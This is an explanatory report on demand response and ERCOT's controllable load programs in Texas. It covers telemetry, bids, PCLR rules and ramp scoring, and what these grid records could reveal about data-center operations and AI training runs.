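# What demand response and controllable load programs reveal about data-center operations and AI training

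## What is demand response, and what does it add to the records a utility already has?

In demand response, an electricity customer changes its consumption in response to price or a signal from a grid operator or utility. Factories, office buildings and households with smart thermostats have taken part for decades. Data centers increasingly do too, some for payment and some because a law or connection agreement requires it. Taking part creates data on the limits the customer declares, the prices it bids, the instructions it receives and the reductions calculated afterwards. Some of these data centers train AI models, and AI companies seldom announce when a training run begins, so the data may interest people outside the electricity business.

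### Why grids want customers to use less

Generation has to match consumption from second to second. When supply runs short, a grid operator can start more power plants if any are left, cut off some customers against their will, or get customers to reduce their use voluntarily, which is called demand response. The *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate electricity markets, gives two examples. Both come from PJM, which operates the grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. During a heat wave in June 2025, when demand peaked at about 162,000 megawatts (MW), PJM used demand response to cut its peaks by more than 4,000 MW. In August, after PJM lost a substation near Baltimore, demand response there cut 230 MW. PJM estimated that this cut and a voltage reduction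 limited a possible 1,200 MW blackout to 20 MW for 28 minutes. Across the seven US wholesale markets, FERC counted 33,272 MW of demand response in 2024, about 6.5% of peak demand.

Data centers have added another motive, faster connection to the grid. According to EPRI, the power industry's research institute, a single new data center can need 100 to 1,000 MW, as much as 80,000 to 800,000 average homes. Supplying that much power at every hour of the year, which the industry calls firm service, often requires upgrading transmission lines first. A customer that agrees to cut its use when the grid is most strained may not have to wait for the upgrades. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that the US grid could recover 76,000 MW of spare capacity if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. For a data center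 running at full power all year, 0.25% is about 22 hours' worth of electricity. Ostrovsky doubts that this is easy, since data centers would otherwise be doing it already.

### Who takes part

The customer is the company that runs the data center, which may not be the company training a model there. For example, Amazon runs a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves the AI developer Anthropic. The utility owns the wires and usually the meter. The grid operator balances supply and demand across the region and runs its wholesale market. In Texas, the grid operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers about 90% of the state's load.

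Customers often deal with the grid operator through an intermediary. ERCOT requires every load that registers as a resource to name a qualified scheduling entity (QSE), a company that handles its market operations and financial settlement. The customer must also meet its wires company's connection requirements and confirm its load's location on the network. Several firms therefore each hold part of a site's record. In other arrangements, the grid operator is not a party to the contract. Google, for example, has agreed on demand response directly with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority.

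### Price, instruction, or condition of connection

Some customers reduce their consumption based on the market price. A controllable load resource (CLR) is a load registered with ERCOT that can raise or lower its consumption under ERCOT's dispatch. The customer bids to buy power up to a stated price, and ERCOT instructs the load to reduce once the wholesale price reaches that level. About every five minutes, ERCOT runs a calculation called security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), which sets the output of generators and the consumption of controllable loads together. Each load's instruction is called its base point. For example, a data center using 200 MW might be willing to pay any price for 120 MW but want the other 80 MW only below $300 per megawatt-hour. Its base point would be 200 MW at a price of $60 and would fall to 120 MW if the price climbed past $300.

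An overview of the ERCOT programs from the Energy Systems Integration Group, ESIG (2026), describes other customers, whose loads SCED does not dispatch. They reduce their load after receiving an electronic message, or a relay disconnects them automatically when the grid's frequency drops. Customers in a separate program, Emergency Response Service, have either 10 or 30 minutes to comply, and ERCOT can call on them before an emergency if its reserves fall below 3,000 MW. ERCOT pays the load resources it selects a day ahead for reserve duty whether or not it curtails them, so a customer can earn money for months without being curtailed.

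The newest arrangements make curtailment a condition of connecting. Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires large loads to curtail when ERCOT is ordering involuntary outages. According to FERC's summary, the requirement applies to loads of 75 MW or more that connect on or after January 1, 2026. ERCOT is also preparing the provisional controllable load resource (PCLR), a category in which part of a new load is firm and SCED dispatches the rest until transmission upgrades are complete. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) says the rule was approved on June 18, 2026, but the category takes effect only once ERCOT has the systems to run it, a project of 8 to 12 months. The PCLR fits more than one kind of demand response, because the customer accepts it to get connected and the market then dispatches the load by price.

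Texas has long let power plants connect before the lines could carry all their output, on the understanding that ERCOT would limit it when necessary. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) treats the new load categories as a test of whether the same arrangement works for consumption, and leaves the answer open. ERCOT's *Planning Guide Revision Request* (2026), a proposal to amend its planning rules, reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority and two neighboring grid operators are working on similar terms.

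### How much power a training run takes

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Both happen in data centers, often on the same kinds of chip, but they draw power differently. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, describe training as thousands of chips running at or near rated power for days to months, with drops of a few seconds when the chips wait for one another or save progress. Inference power rises and falls with user activity over the day and the week.

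Describing the size of a run requires two units. Megawatts (MW) measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment. Megawatt-hours (MWh) measure energy, the amount it uses over a period. A site that draws a steady 100 MW for a day uses 2,400 MWh.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI (now SpaceXAI) used 310,000 MWh to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch multiplied 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts. It then doubled the result to account for the other hardware around the chips, added 20% for cooling and power conversion, and multiplied by three quarters because average power draw is below the peak. The figure for chip time is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the error could be large.

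Knowing exactly how much energy a training run used would not tell us how much power it drew. xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus, its Memphis data center, which grew from 100,000 chips to 200,000 at around that time. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper written with Epoch AI, says it is unclear how many were online for the run. The electricity bill would show the same total energy whether the run relied entirely on 100,000 H100s or on 200,000, but Epoch's numbers imply about 102 days at an average of 126 MW in the first case and 51 days at 252 MW in the second.

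EPRI estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 drew roughly 100 to 150 MW each. With 100,000 chips, Colossus had a peak capacity of about 150 MW, or 5% of the local utility's peak demand, while the cluster for OpenAI's GPT-4 drew 22 MW. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days. Epoch AI found that the power drawn by the largest runs had grown 2.2 times a year. Extrapolating at that rate from 150 MW in 2025 gives about 330 MW in 2026.

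Sites have grown. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW of computing capacity as of November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These are estimates of how much power the equipment can draw, and Epoch expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Actual draw may be lower, and a site may run many jobs at once.

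EPRI notes that the start dates of training runs are generally not public. Power records are an appealing place to look for them because a utility can easily see loads of this size that last for weeks. Individual runs are hard to pick out, though, because operators rarely leave expensive chips idle. When a run ends, they give the cluster other work, much of it research, and demand stays fairly continuous. As of 2025, Epoch AI thought that AI power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. A run may also be spread across several sites, as Google's Gemini training was, in which case no single utility supplies all of its power.

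### What the utility measures anyway

A utility keeps two sorts of record on a large customer. One is telemetry, the measurements and status signals that equipment sends automatically and continuously to a control center. The *Real-time Monitoring Data Specification* (2025) from Texas-New Mexico Power (TNMP), a wires company in the ERCOT region, provides an example. On a radial line, which is fed from one end only, TNMP measures power at the source. It also collects voltage at its stations and the open or closed position of breakers. Its system samples power and voltage every ten seconds and breaker positions every four. TNMP collects these values so that its operators can monitor the network. The specification does not single out data centers and is unrelated to demand response.

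Interval data is coarser, giving only the total energy used in each fixed period, such as 15 minutes or an hour. It is used mainly for billing and settlement. FERC reports that about three quarters of US industrial meters in 2023 were advanced meters, which record usage at least hourly and deliver it at least daily. If a 15-minute interval shows 25 MWh, the site may have drawn 100 MW throughout, or 150 MW for ten minutes and nothing for five. Ten-second telemetry would provide 90 readings over that interval, enough to distinguish the two cases.

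Both records normally cover only the electricity a site draws from the grid, so a utility's meter would understate the electricity used in a training run powered largely on site. Epoch AI believes that mobile gas turbines supplied most of the electricity at Colossus while Grok 4 was in training.

### What participation adds

With or without a demand-response program, then, the utility has a fairly detailed curve of the site's power. A program adds information about what the customer could do, planned to do, or did on request. Take the 200 MW data center again:

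- It declares limits. ERCOT calls them maximum and low power consumption (MPC and LPC). A meter reading of 195 MW gives no clue to how much of the load the operator can shed, whereas an LPC of 120 MW puts the removable part at 75 MW.
- It files schedules. Metering covers the past, while a schedule covers the hours or days ahead and may change before the load does.
- It names the price at which it would stop. Our data center gives up 80 MW at $300 per MWh, so at that price an hour of the affected computing is worth about $24,000 in electricity to whoever sets the bid. The bid may also reflect contract penalties or trading strategy, which makes it a rough guide to the value of the computing.
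- Someone calculates a baseline, an estimate of what it would have consumed without the curtailment. FERC defines demand response as a change from "normal consumption patterns", and a program that pays for reductions often needs a number for normal. If the baseline is 190 MW and the meter shows 115 MW, the credited reduction is 75 MW. But if the site had finished a big job the night before and would have used only 130 MW anyway, it really gave up 15 MW.
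- It responds to a signal whose time and size are on file. A fall from 190 to 115 MW could have many causes. If the instruction went out five minutes earlier, one explanation becomes far more likely than the rest.

That last item matters because data centers also drop load without being instructed to. Mughees and colleagues cite at least 26 events between 2023 and 2025 in which large computing loads in ERCOT tripped during routine voltage disturbances, and a July 2026 line fault in Northern Virginia that disconnected more than 3,000 MW of data centers. On a power curve alone, such a trip can look much like a curtailment or the end of a computing job. A log of instructions helps distinguish them, but it doesn't show what computing stopped.

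The number of these five additions available for a site depends on its demand response arrangement. Dispatch by price provides the most complete set, and ESIG lists real-time telemetry as a requirement for this arrangement. An Emergency Response Service customer does not have to register as a load resource. A data center that only has to shut down during a declared emergency may go years without producing a response to examine.

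## What must a controllable load send to the Texas grid operator?

A controllable load in Texas sends ERCOT live figures for its consumption, its limits and how fast it can change, along with a plan for the hours ahead and a price bid. For a data center, these records describe the site's electrical load in detail, but they include very little about the computers inside because ERCOT doesn't require the site to report its jobs, customers or number of chips.

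### Registration and qualification

*The Texas Flex* (Rhodes and Weber, 2026) describes the steps for a CLR in order. The load registers through a QSE and a resource entity, the company that owns or controls the load. It then provides telemetry, passes ERCOT's qualification requirements, and follows dispatch from then on.

A site's size affects how much its telemetry shows. Butler (2026), ERCOT's manager of resource forecasting, says in the presentation *ERCOT Operations* that sites under 10 MW in the same load zone can register together as an aggregate. Their telemetry then covers the whole group. A site big enough for one of the largest training runs is too large to join an aggregate, so its telemetry describes one location.

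Parts of the qualification process for data centers were still undecided this year. *PCLR Origin Story Part 2* (Sharma Frank, 2026), a post by a consultant who has pressed ERCOT to connect flexible data centers sooner, lists issues that were unsettled in March. They include the timeline and requirements for qualification and the need for performance tests, such as a trial curtailment. A trial would produce an unusually clear record, because the load would drop by a known amount at a known time, with no grid shortage to explain it.

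When a large load applies to connect, ERCOT classifies it as a data center, a cryptocurrency mine, an industrial plant, a hydrogen producer, or a mix of data center and crypto. In April 2026, data centers accounted for 388,690 MW of requests, almost 90% of the total. Rhodes and Weber suspect that much of this is for AI, but note that ERCOT's data do not separate AI data centers from the rest.

ERCOT is more likely to learn how a site's load divides between computing and cooling from engineering models than from the market. In slides on modeling requirements, ERCOT (2026) treats cooling and mechanical equipment separately when describing how a large computing load should behave during a voltage disturbance. For example, cooling equipment may disconnect if voltage falls below 35% of normal. A developer that models its site this way has to know roughly how the load divides. In June, ERCOT was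 also reviewing a proposal to clarify what model data large loads submit and when. But a model describes how engineers expect the site to behave, and it won't change when one training run ends and another begins.

### The operating plan and the bid

The QSE files a current operating plan, which gives the expected status and limits of each resource for the hours and days ahead. This is the part of the record that could show a change in operations before it happens. If a data center intends to shut down a building for a week of maintenance, the limits in the plan for that week should reflect the shutdown.

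The plan is less useful for learning about unexpected changes. Under the June 2026 edition of ERCOT's Nodal Protocols, the rulebook of the Texas market, a QSE has up to 15 minutes after a change other than a forced outage to update a resource's status by telemetry, and up to 60 minutes to update the plan. If an operator shuts its site down at 2:00 p.m. because a run has finished early, ERCOT would see consumption fall first, then a new status by 2:15 and a new plan by 3:00. If the operator instead starts another job at the same power, it has nothing to update.

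A bid can have several steps for different blocks of load. QSEs have been able to update bids and offers for all resources in real time since August 23, 2024, according to ERCOT's notice to market participants, *Implementation Details for NPRRs 1058, 1131, and OBDRR 040* (2024).

A data center's operator can therefore adjust its bid to the state of the computing. It might raise the bid while a run is hard to interrupt and lower it once the run has saved its progress. A jump in the bid while consumption stayed flat would be a rare sign of a change inside the building, but it could also mean that a trader had revised their forecast of evening prices.

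### What the telemetry contains

Section 6.5.5.2(6) of ERCOT's Protocols lists the real-time data that load resources must send. The table shows every item, with values that a hypothetical data center might send at 4:55 on a summer afternoon. The site can draw 300 MW, is drawing 290 MW, and has not sold any reserves.

| What the QSE sends | Value for the example site |
|---|---|
| Net power consumption | 290 MW |
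| Maximum power consumption (MPC) | 300 MW |
| Low power consumption (LPC) | 60 MW |
| Normal ramp rates, up and down, blended over five minutes | 20 MW a minute each way |
| Resource status | Online and available for dispatch |
| Breaker status, if applicable | Closed |
| Net reactive power, for a single-site CLR of 10 MW or more | 59 MVAr |
| Current physical capability to provide responsive reserve | 0 MW |
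| Ramp rate for each other reserve product | Not applicable |
| Scheduled power consumption, for a CLR providing non-spinning reserve | Not applicable |
| Forecast consumption two hours ahead, for an aggregate providing non-spinning reserve | Not applicable |
| Reserve that the customer itself supplies through an under-frequency relay | 0 MW |
| Status of that relay, if the load needs one to qualify | Not applicable |
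| Any other data that ERCOT and the QSE agree on for reliability | None |

**Net consumption** is the most basic item. By Epoch AI's method for Grok 4, an H100 accounts for about 1.26 kilowatts on average, including its share of other hardware and cooling, so 290 MW would run about 230,000 H100s. ERCOT can't estimate the number of chips from telemetry alone, because it would need to know which chips the site has and how heavily they are used.

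The net figure, like an ordinary meter reading, leaves out any power the site generates for itself. ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) describes a proposed rule change that would narrow this gap. QSEs would have to telemeter on-site generators larger than 10 MW that have relays to stop them from feeding power into the grid. With both figures, ERCOT could estimate the site's true consumption much more closely.

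**LPC and MPC** show that our site can drop by 230 MW and rise by 10 MW. The remaining 60 MW might be pumps and chillers that must keep running, storage and networking equipment, or computing that the owner refuses to interrupt at any price. ERCOT receives only the total. If the LPC suddenly rose from 60 to 200 MW, more of the site's load would have become hard to switch off. The cause could be a new training run, a new inference customer, or a fault in the control software.

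**Ramp rates** probably reflect the operator's procedures more than its chips. Training hardware can shed much of its load within seconds, as it does when chips wait for one another. An operator that declares a rate of 20 MW a minute may want time to save training progress, reduce cooling gradually, or avoid disturbing the grid. The declared rate is also blended over five minutes, so it doesn't show whether part of the load moves faster than the rest.

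**Status and breaker position** show only whether a site is connected and available, and most of what interests an observer of AI training happens while the site is connected. New rules would make the status stricter. Sharma Frank explains that a CLR could report an outage only if it "is truly outaged" and consuming nothing. A data center idling at 5% of its capacity would still count as online.

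**Reactive power** is the part of the power in an alternating-current system that supports magnetic and electric fields without doing any net work. Engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Motors in chillers and pumps tend to draw a lot of it, while modern server power supplies mostly correct for it, so the ratio of reactive to real power might, in principle, indicate how much of the load is cooling. I would not expect the ratio to be very useful at a real site, because backup power systems and capacitors also alter it.

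**The reserve items** apply only to loads that sell reserves, which is capacity ERCOT pays to have ready. Responsive reserve stops a sudden fall in frequency, and non-spinning reserve covers slower shortfalls. A CLR that provides non-spinning reserve has to send its scheduled power consumption, meaning the power it would use if ERCOT had not called on the reserve. If the schedule is 290 MW and the site is at 240 MW after a call, the reduction is 50 MW. The schedule serves as a baseline that the customer declares and updates over time. It could also help in understanding the site's computing, because a drop in the schedule to 150 MW with no call from ERCOT would mean the site's operator had decided to use less power for its own reasons.

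Only aggregates have to forecast their consumption two hours ahead, although a forecast from a large single site would reveal more. Rhodes and Weber report that the draft rules bar PCLRs from selling reserves, so PCLRs would not send the reserve items. The relay items matter mainly for loads that disconnect automatically when grid frequency drops.

**Other agreed data** is an open-ended category for data that ERCOT and a QSE agree to share for reliability purposes. It could include advance notice of large jobs, for instance, because an unexpected 200 MW jump in load is a reliability problem whatever causes it.

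ERCOT's *Protocol Library* shows several changes to Section 6 of the rulebook between June and November 2026. According to ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Protocol Revisions* (2026), the August 28 revision changed the rules for SCED but not the telemetry list. Other revisions may have changed individual items on the list.

### How the data travels

QSEs and ERCOT exchange these values over a link that uses the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP), an industry standard for connecting control rooms. ERCOT (2025) sets out the requirements in a handbook. Each value can carry a tag showing whether a field device measured it, an operator typed it in, software calculated it from other values, or ERCOT's model of the grid estimated it. These tags help people interpret the record later. Six hours at exactly 290 MW might look like a very steady training run, but if the tag is "manual", an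 operator may have typed in the number when a sensor broke and nobody updated it.

Data points are named after grid equipment. Each name has at most 32 characters, with eight for the station and eight for the equipment, and the handbook advises keeping it close to the name of the corresponding part of the network. The names can be used to find a place on the grid, but identifying who rents the servers there requires other information.

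The wires companies send ERCOT data on individual loads as well, so ERCOT may have a second measurement to compare with the QSE's.

SCED needs a current consumption figure each time it runs, which is at least every five minutes or so. Loads that provide regulation service, a reserve that corrects small imbalances from moment to moment, need much faster communication. Training produces dips in consumption that last a few seconds, and an analyst with only one value per dispatch run would miss nearly all of them.

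### One afternoon at a 300-MW site

The example site bids to stop consuming its flexible 230 MW when the price reaches $400 per megawatt-hour. At 4:55 p.m. the price is $85. Then a power plant fails, and the price passes $400 at 5:00.

| Dispatch run | Price per MWh | Base point | Consumption five minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 p.m. | $430 | 190 MW | 190 MW |
| 5:05 p.m. | $520 | 90 MW | 90 MW |
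| 5:10 p.m. | $600 | 60 MW | 60 MW |

The site's load can fall by only 20 MW a minute, or 100 MW between one dispatch run and the next, so it can't drop straight to the 60 MW that price alone would dictate. SCED instead sets the first base point at 190 MW, the second at 90 MW and the third at 60 MW. The last 30 MW takes a minute and a half, so the site reaches 60 MW at about 5:11:30.

An ordinary 15-minute meter would record only a total of about 37 MWh between 5:00 and 5:15, while ERCOT's record shows the starting load, the rate of change, the minimum load and the instruction behind each step.

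If everything goes to plan, ERCOT learns little between 5:00 and 5:15. It already knew at 4:55 that the site could drop to 60 MW, that this would take eleven and a half minutes, and that the price was $400. Departures from these declarations are more informative than a response that confirms them. If consumption got stuck at 130 MW, ERCOT would learn that 70 MW of the load declared as flexible was not. If consumption fell to 60 MW within 20 seconds, either the site could shut down much faster than declared or the site's operator had lost control of the shutdown.

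ERCOT can check compliance by comparing the telemetered consumption with the base point. Both figures are in megawatts at the grid connection, and the customer chooses how to reach the base point. Sharma Frank's list of possible methods includes on-site gas turbines, energy storage and shifting computing work. If the site had started 230 MW of turbines and left every chip running, its net consumption would have fallen to the same 60 MW, and it would also have complied.

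The price drops below $400 at 6:10, and the base points climb again at up to 100 MW per run. A quick return to 290 MW would suggest that the site's operator had work waiting. If the site stopped at 150 MW, ERCOT would expect a lower MPC or another change in the telemetry to account for it. The site's operator might have moved the work to another state during the curtailment, or the job might have failed to restart.

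### What a $400 bid implies about the computing

The $400 bid implies that an hour of computing on the flexible 230 MW is worth at most about $92,000 to the data-center operator, after allowing for any other costs that stopping would save or create. At the example's $600 price, the operator avoids paying $138,000 by stopping for the hour.

At 1.26 kilowatts per H100, a bid of $400 per megawatt-hour works out to about 50 cents per chip-hour. Ignoring other costs, an operator that could rent out the same chip for $2 an hour would keep running until electricity reached almost $1,600 per megawatt-hour. A $400 bid therefore suggests low-value computing, such as cryptocurrency mining, batch jobs that can wait, or work on otherwise idle chips. A company in a hurry to finish its next model would be unlikely to bid so low.

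Bids become less informative as computing becomes more valuable. Rhodes and Weber give ERCOT's wholesale price cap as $5,000 per megawatt-hour, or about $6.30 per H100-hour on the same assumptions. They also cite research in which some ERCOT customers valued lost power at around $667,000 per megawatt-hour, more than 130 times the cap. Such a customer can keep its true figure private by bidding at the cap or by raising its LPC so that the load is not available for dispatch. ERCOT would be unable to tell a training run worth $10 per chip-hour from one worth $500.

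Other factors can make a bid differ from the value of the computing. The company that sets the bid may be a landlord whose tenant receives a fixed payment for each interruption, in which case the bid reflects the lease. A pause also seldom destroys a training run. If the run has saved its progress, the customer loses an hour of chip time and finishes later, so it is pricing the delay. Rhodes and Weber suggest that AI companies may put a very high value on avoiding delay, given how much they are spending on data centers.

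### How many controllable loads there are

No public count of CLRs seems to separate bitcoin mines from AI data centers. Butler's presentation explains what a CLR is and which markets it can enter, but doesn't give a count. It does report that large loads totaling about 438,000 MW were seeking to connect as of May 21, 2026, about 89% of it for data centers, but requesting a connection is not the same as registering as a CLR. The total is about five times ERCOT's record peak demand of 85,508 MW, and Rhodes and Weber think it unlikely that ERCOT can connect all of these loads.

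Bitcoin mines are a more natural fit for controllable load resource (CLR) status than AI data centers. A miner can calculate what a megawatt-hour earns it from the price of bitcoin and the efficiency of its machines, and it loses no accumulated work when it stops, so its bid should be close to its break-even price. An AI developer has a harder calculation and usually more to lose. The prospect of connecting to the grid years earlier may make CLR status more attractive to AI developers, but without a count of CLRs by type, nobody outside ERCOT can say how much of the existing CLR record comes from AI.

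### Dispatch at the load's own location

In November 2024 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, approved a change that would make the record more specific to each site. SCED now treats a CLR as if it were spread across its load zone, a large region with a single averaged price. ERCOT's *Implement Nodal Dispatch and Energy Settlement for Controllable Load Resources* (2023), known as NPRR1188, would give each CLR other than an aggregate its own node, or point on the network. ERCOT would dispatch the CLR at that node and charge it the node's price.

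The difference lies in the shift factor, the share of a change in consumption that shows up on a particular power line. Suppose a line is overloaded by 40 MW and our data center is right next to it, with a shift factor of 0.5. Cutting the site's consumption by 80 MW would remove the overload. If SCED used a zonal average of 0.05 instead, it would calculate that the same relief required an 800 MW cut. Sharma Frank argues that zonal factors misrepresent how very large loads affect the network, since each is big enough to be its own zone.

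Under nodal dispatch, two data centers in the same zone with the same bid could get different base points at the same time because of one congested line. An analyst who saw one site drop by 80 MW while its neighbor did not would need to check the local price before concluding that a training run had stopped.

The change does not appear to be in force yet. It takes effect only once ERCOT has the software ready. NPRR1188 amends Section 7 of the Protocols, among others, and none of the 2026 editions up to November 6 lists a revision to that section. Sharma Frank reports that work began in December 2025, with a target of late 2026 or early 2027. ERCOT (2023) estimated in its impact analysis that the project would take 18 to 24 months. Counting from December 2025, it would finish between June and December 2027, later than the target.

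## What do other curtailment rules in Texas reveal?

Texas has several other ways to get large customers to cut their consumption, but most produce less data than dispatching a controllable load does. ERCOT generally uses them only when the grid is short of power. The provisional controllable load resource (PCLR) will be an exception, because SCED will also dispatch PCLRs in ordinary conditions, but none is operating yet. The state has also begun collecting a lot of information about data centers through Senate Bill 6 and an audit, though nearly all of it describes sites before they open.

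### What each arrangement records

The table draws mainly on Butler's presentation. "Reserves" here means capacity that can respond immediately when grid frequency falls. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from how the arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Notice | Data sent beforehand | Data sent live | Proof of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load resource on a frequency relay | Frequency falls to the relay's setting | None | Registration, operating plan, reserve offer | Consumption, limits, breaker and relay status | Probably telemetry before and after the trip |
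| Load resource that follows messages | ERCOT calls on the reserve | 10 minutes for contingency reserve | Registration, operating plan, reserve offer | Consumption and limits | Probably telemetry before and after the message |
| Emergency Response Service | Reserves below 3,000 MW, or a declared emergency | 10 or 30 minutes | Seasonal offer through a QSE | None listed | Probably interval data against a baseline |
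| Voluntary early curtailment load | Reserves below 3,100 MW and unable to recover within 30 minutes | 30 minutes to ramp down | Registration through a QSE | None listed | Not yet clear |
| PCLR | Price or an overloaded line | A new base point about every five minutes | Notarized commitment, connection schedule, operating plan, bid | Same as a CLR, without the reserve items | Consumption against base point, plus a monthly ramp score |
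| Mandatory curtailment under Senate Bill 6 | Actual or expected involuntary outages | Not final | Backup generation, duplicate requests | Probably whatever the wires company measures | Probably the wires company's meters |

Shutdowns triggered by **frequency relays** are the easiest to interpret. The US grid runs at 60 hertz, and a load that sells responsive reserve needs a relay set to trip at 59.7 hertz or higher. If 20 sites drop off in the second that frequency reaches 59.7 hertz, the relays can explain it without 20 computing jobs having ended together. The trip shows little beyond how much load was behind the breaker.

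The customer's decision to offer the reserve may be more interesting. An operator running a job it can't risk losing might stop offering for a few weeks, but it might also stop because the price of reserves had fallen.

**Electronic messages** give the data-center operator time to prepare. *ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service*, by Du, describes a ten-minute ramp for loads that sell this reserve, which ERCOT can use to replace lost generation. Ten minutes may be enough to save a training run's progress before cutting power. A gradual decline in grid demand would suggest a controlled shutdown, although a battery or generator taking over the load could equally cause it.

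ERCOT has less contact with sites that provide **Emergency Response Service** than with registered load resources. It buys the service by season through offers from QSEs, and sites don't have to send it their limits and live consumption, as registered load resources do. With only interval data, ERCOT could confirm that a site reduced its consumption but not how quickly.

**Voluntary early curtailment** would begin slightly earlier in a shortage, when reserves fall below 3,100 MW instead of 3,000 MW. The customer would register with ERCOT, receive a message through its QSE and ramp down within 30 minutes. As of June 2026, ERCOT had not yet built the systems this category needs. Once it operates, it would first provide a list of large loads whose owners are willing to stop before an emergency begins.

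### The firm and flexible parts of a PCLR

The Public Utility Commission's decision of June 18, 2026, covered two linked rule changes: NPRR1325, which amends the market rules, and PGRR145, which amends the planning guide. According to ERCOT's record of the decision, the commission adopted NPRR1325 as ERCOT's board had recommended it, with changes that ERCOT staff proposed on May 15.

The two changes create Batch Zero, a single study of many large connection requests. According to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026), the study produces two figures for each load. The low power consumption (LPC) is the most power the site can draw on a firm basis, and the maximum power consumption (MPC) is the full peak demand the customer wants. A customer can exceed its LPC only if it chooses PCLR status or pairs its load with on-site generation.

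Suppose a developer wants 300 MW and the study finds that the grid can reliably supply only 60 MW until a new line is finished. As an ordinary load, the site would have to stay at or below 60 MW. As a PCLR, it could use up to 300 MW whenever its base point allowed. In exchange, it would have to follow SCED whenever it was consuming power, and ERCOT would not promise that the other 240 MW would ever be available. Even the firm 60 MW could be cut under the emergency curtailment that Senate Bill 6 requires.

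An ordinary CLR's operator can raise its LPC to protect a job it does not want to interrupt, but a PCLR's operator can never declare an LPC above the maximum from the study. Our site's LPC would stay at or below 60 MW even during a $1 billion training run, so ERCOT would never see a jump above 60 MW that might hint at what the site was running.

### When a high bid is not enough

The operator could instead submit a very high bid, but SCED can lower a PCLR's bid to a cap when a nearby power line is overloaded. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2026), a draft from May, explains how the cap is calculated, and the approved rule keeps this kind of cap.

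SCED sets a maximum price for relieving each line. If relief would cost more, SCED lets the line overload. Suppose the maximum for a line is $4,000 per megawatt-hour, and half of any change in our site's consumption shows up on that line. Cutting the site's consumption by 1 MW relieves the line by half a megawatt, which is worth $2,000. If the general price of electricity is $100, the cut is worth $2,100, so a site bidding $5,000 would keep running while the line stayed overloaded.

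The cap prevents this by lowering the bid to $2,099.99, one cent below the value of the cut. In the draft, the cap applies only if the price of relieving the line reached at least 90% of its maximum in the previous dispatch run and the site's shift factor on the line is at least 2%. If several lines qualify, SCED uses the lowest resulting cap.

For someone studying the computing, the submitted bid is more useful than the adjusted one, which depends on the network. A $5,000 bid suggests that the operator badly wanted to keep running, for whatever reason. If the site drops by 150 MW after the adjustment, that shows the line was overloaded, not that the operator thought the work was worth less than $2,099.99.

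### Ramp limits and the monthly score

A PCLR must be able to reduce its consumption by 10% to 20% of its flexible range per minute, and may increase it by no more than 20% per minute. Our site has a flexible range of 240 MW, so it must be able to shed 24 to 48 MW per minute, which would remove the entire flexible load in five to ten minutes. The 20 MW per minute in the earlier example, which was acceptable for an ordinary CLR, would be too slow.

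These limits apply whenever the site is consuming energy, not only during a curtailment. Taken literally, they would require an operator starting a 240 MW job to spread the increase over at least five minutes. A job that crashed and shed 240 MW in a few seconds would break the limit. The operator might use batteries or dummy computing to smooth the change, which would make the start or end of a training run less distinct in the power record.

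ERCOT will score each PCLR every month on the share of one-minute intervals in which its telemetered ramp rates comply. The passing score is 90%. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a site could fail in 4,320 of them, the equivalent of three full days, and still pass. ERCOT excludes minutes in which it has told the site to depart from the limits for reliability. A failing score leads to a review, and a site that fails repeatedly can lose its PCLR status.

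The rule is not entirely clear about what the score measures. If ERCOT scores the normal ramp rate that QSEs already declare, a site could lose 240 MW in two seconds without affecting its score. If ERCOT calculates the rate from actual consumption, it will have a minute-by-minute record of abrupt changes. That record would help identify interruptions, though it would also include changes caused by cooling faults and voltage disturbances.

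### What a PCLR gives up, and how it leaves

Like the draft, the approved rule bars PCLRs from selling reserves. During a curtailment, ERCOT would therefore not have the operator's own figure for how much power our site would otherwise have used.

PCLR status creates other records before the site opens. The developer signs a notarized form that gives the developer's name, the facility's name and address, and the load's number in the connection queue. After the study, ERCOT adds an end date and a maximum LPC for each year. A separate commissioning plan gives the expected date of each load increase, up to the site's final peak. If the site is sold, the buyer has ten days to notify ERCOT and submit a new form.

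If a plan shows 100 MW in one year and 300 MW two years later, an observer could work out when the site will become large enough for a major training run. The observer still wouldn't know whether the owner will use the site for training or whether the chips will arrive on time.

At the end date, the owner can convert the site to firm load or another type of load resource. If the owner does nothing, the site remains a PCLR. An owner who wants to leave earlier must give 120 days' written notice and then stay within the maximum LPC until ERCOT and the utility have completed new studies. Under that limit, our site would lose access to 240 MW, so an owner is unlikely to leave early just to protect one training run.

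A site that converts to firm load no longer has to submit bids or follow base points. If it doesn't register for another program, it also stops sending telemetry as a load resource. The most detailed record of a large AI site might therefore cover only the years when the local grid was inadequate.

No such record exists yet. ERCOT paused Batch Zero on August 3, 2026, after Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to its grid. It also stopped approving new connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public notice lifting the pause as of November 28.

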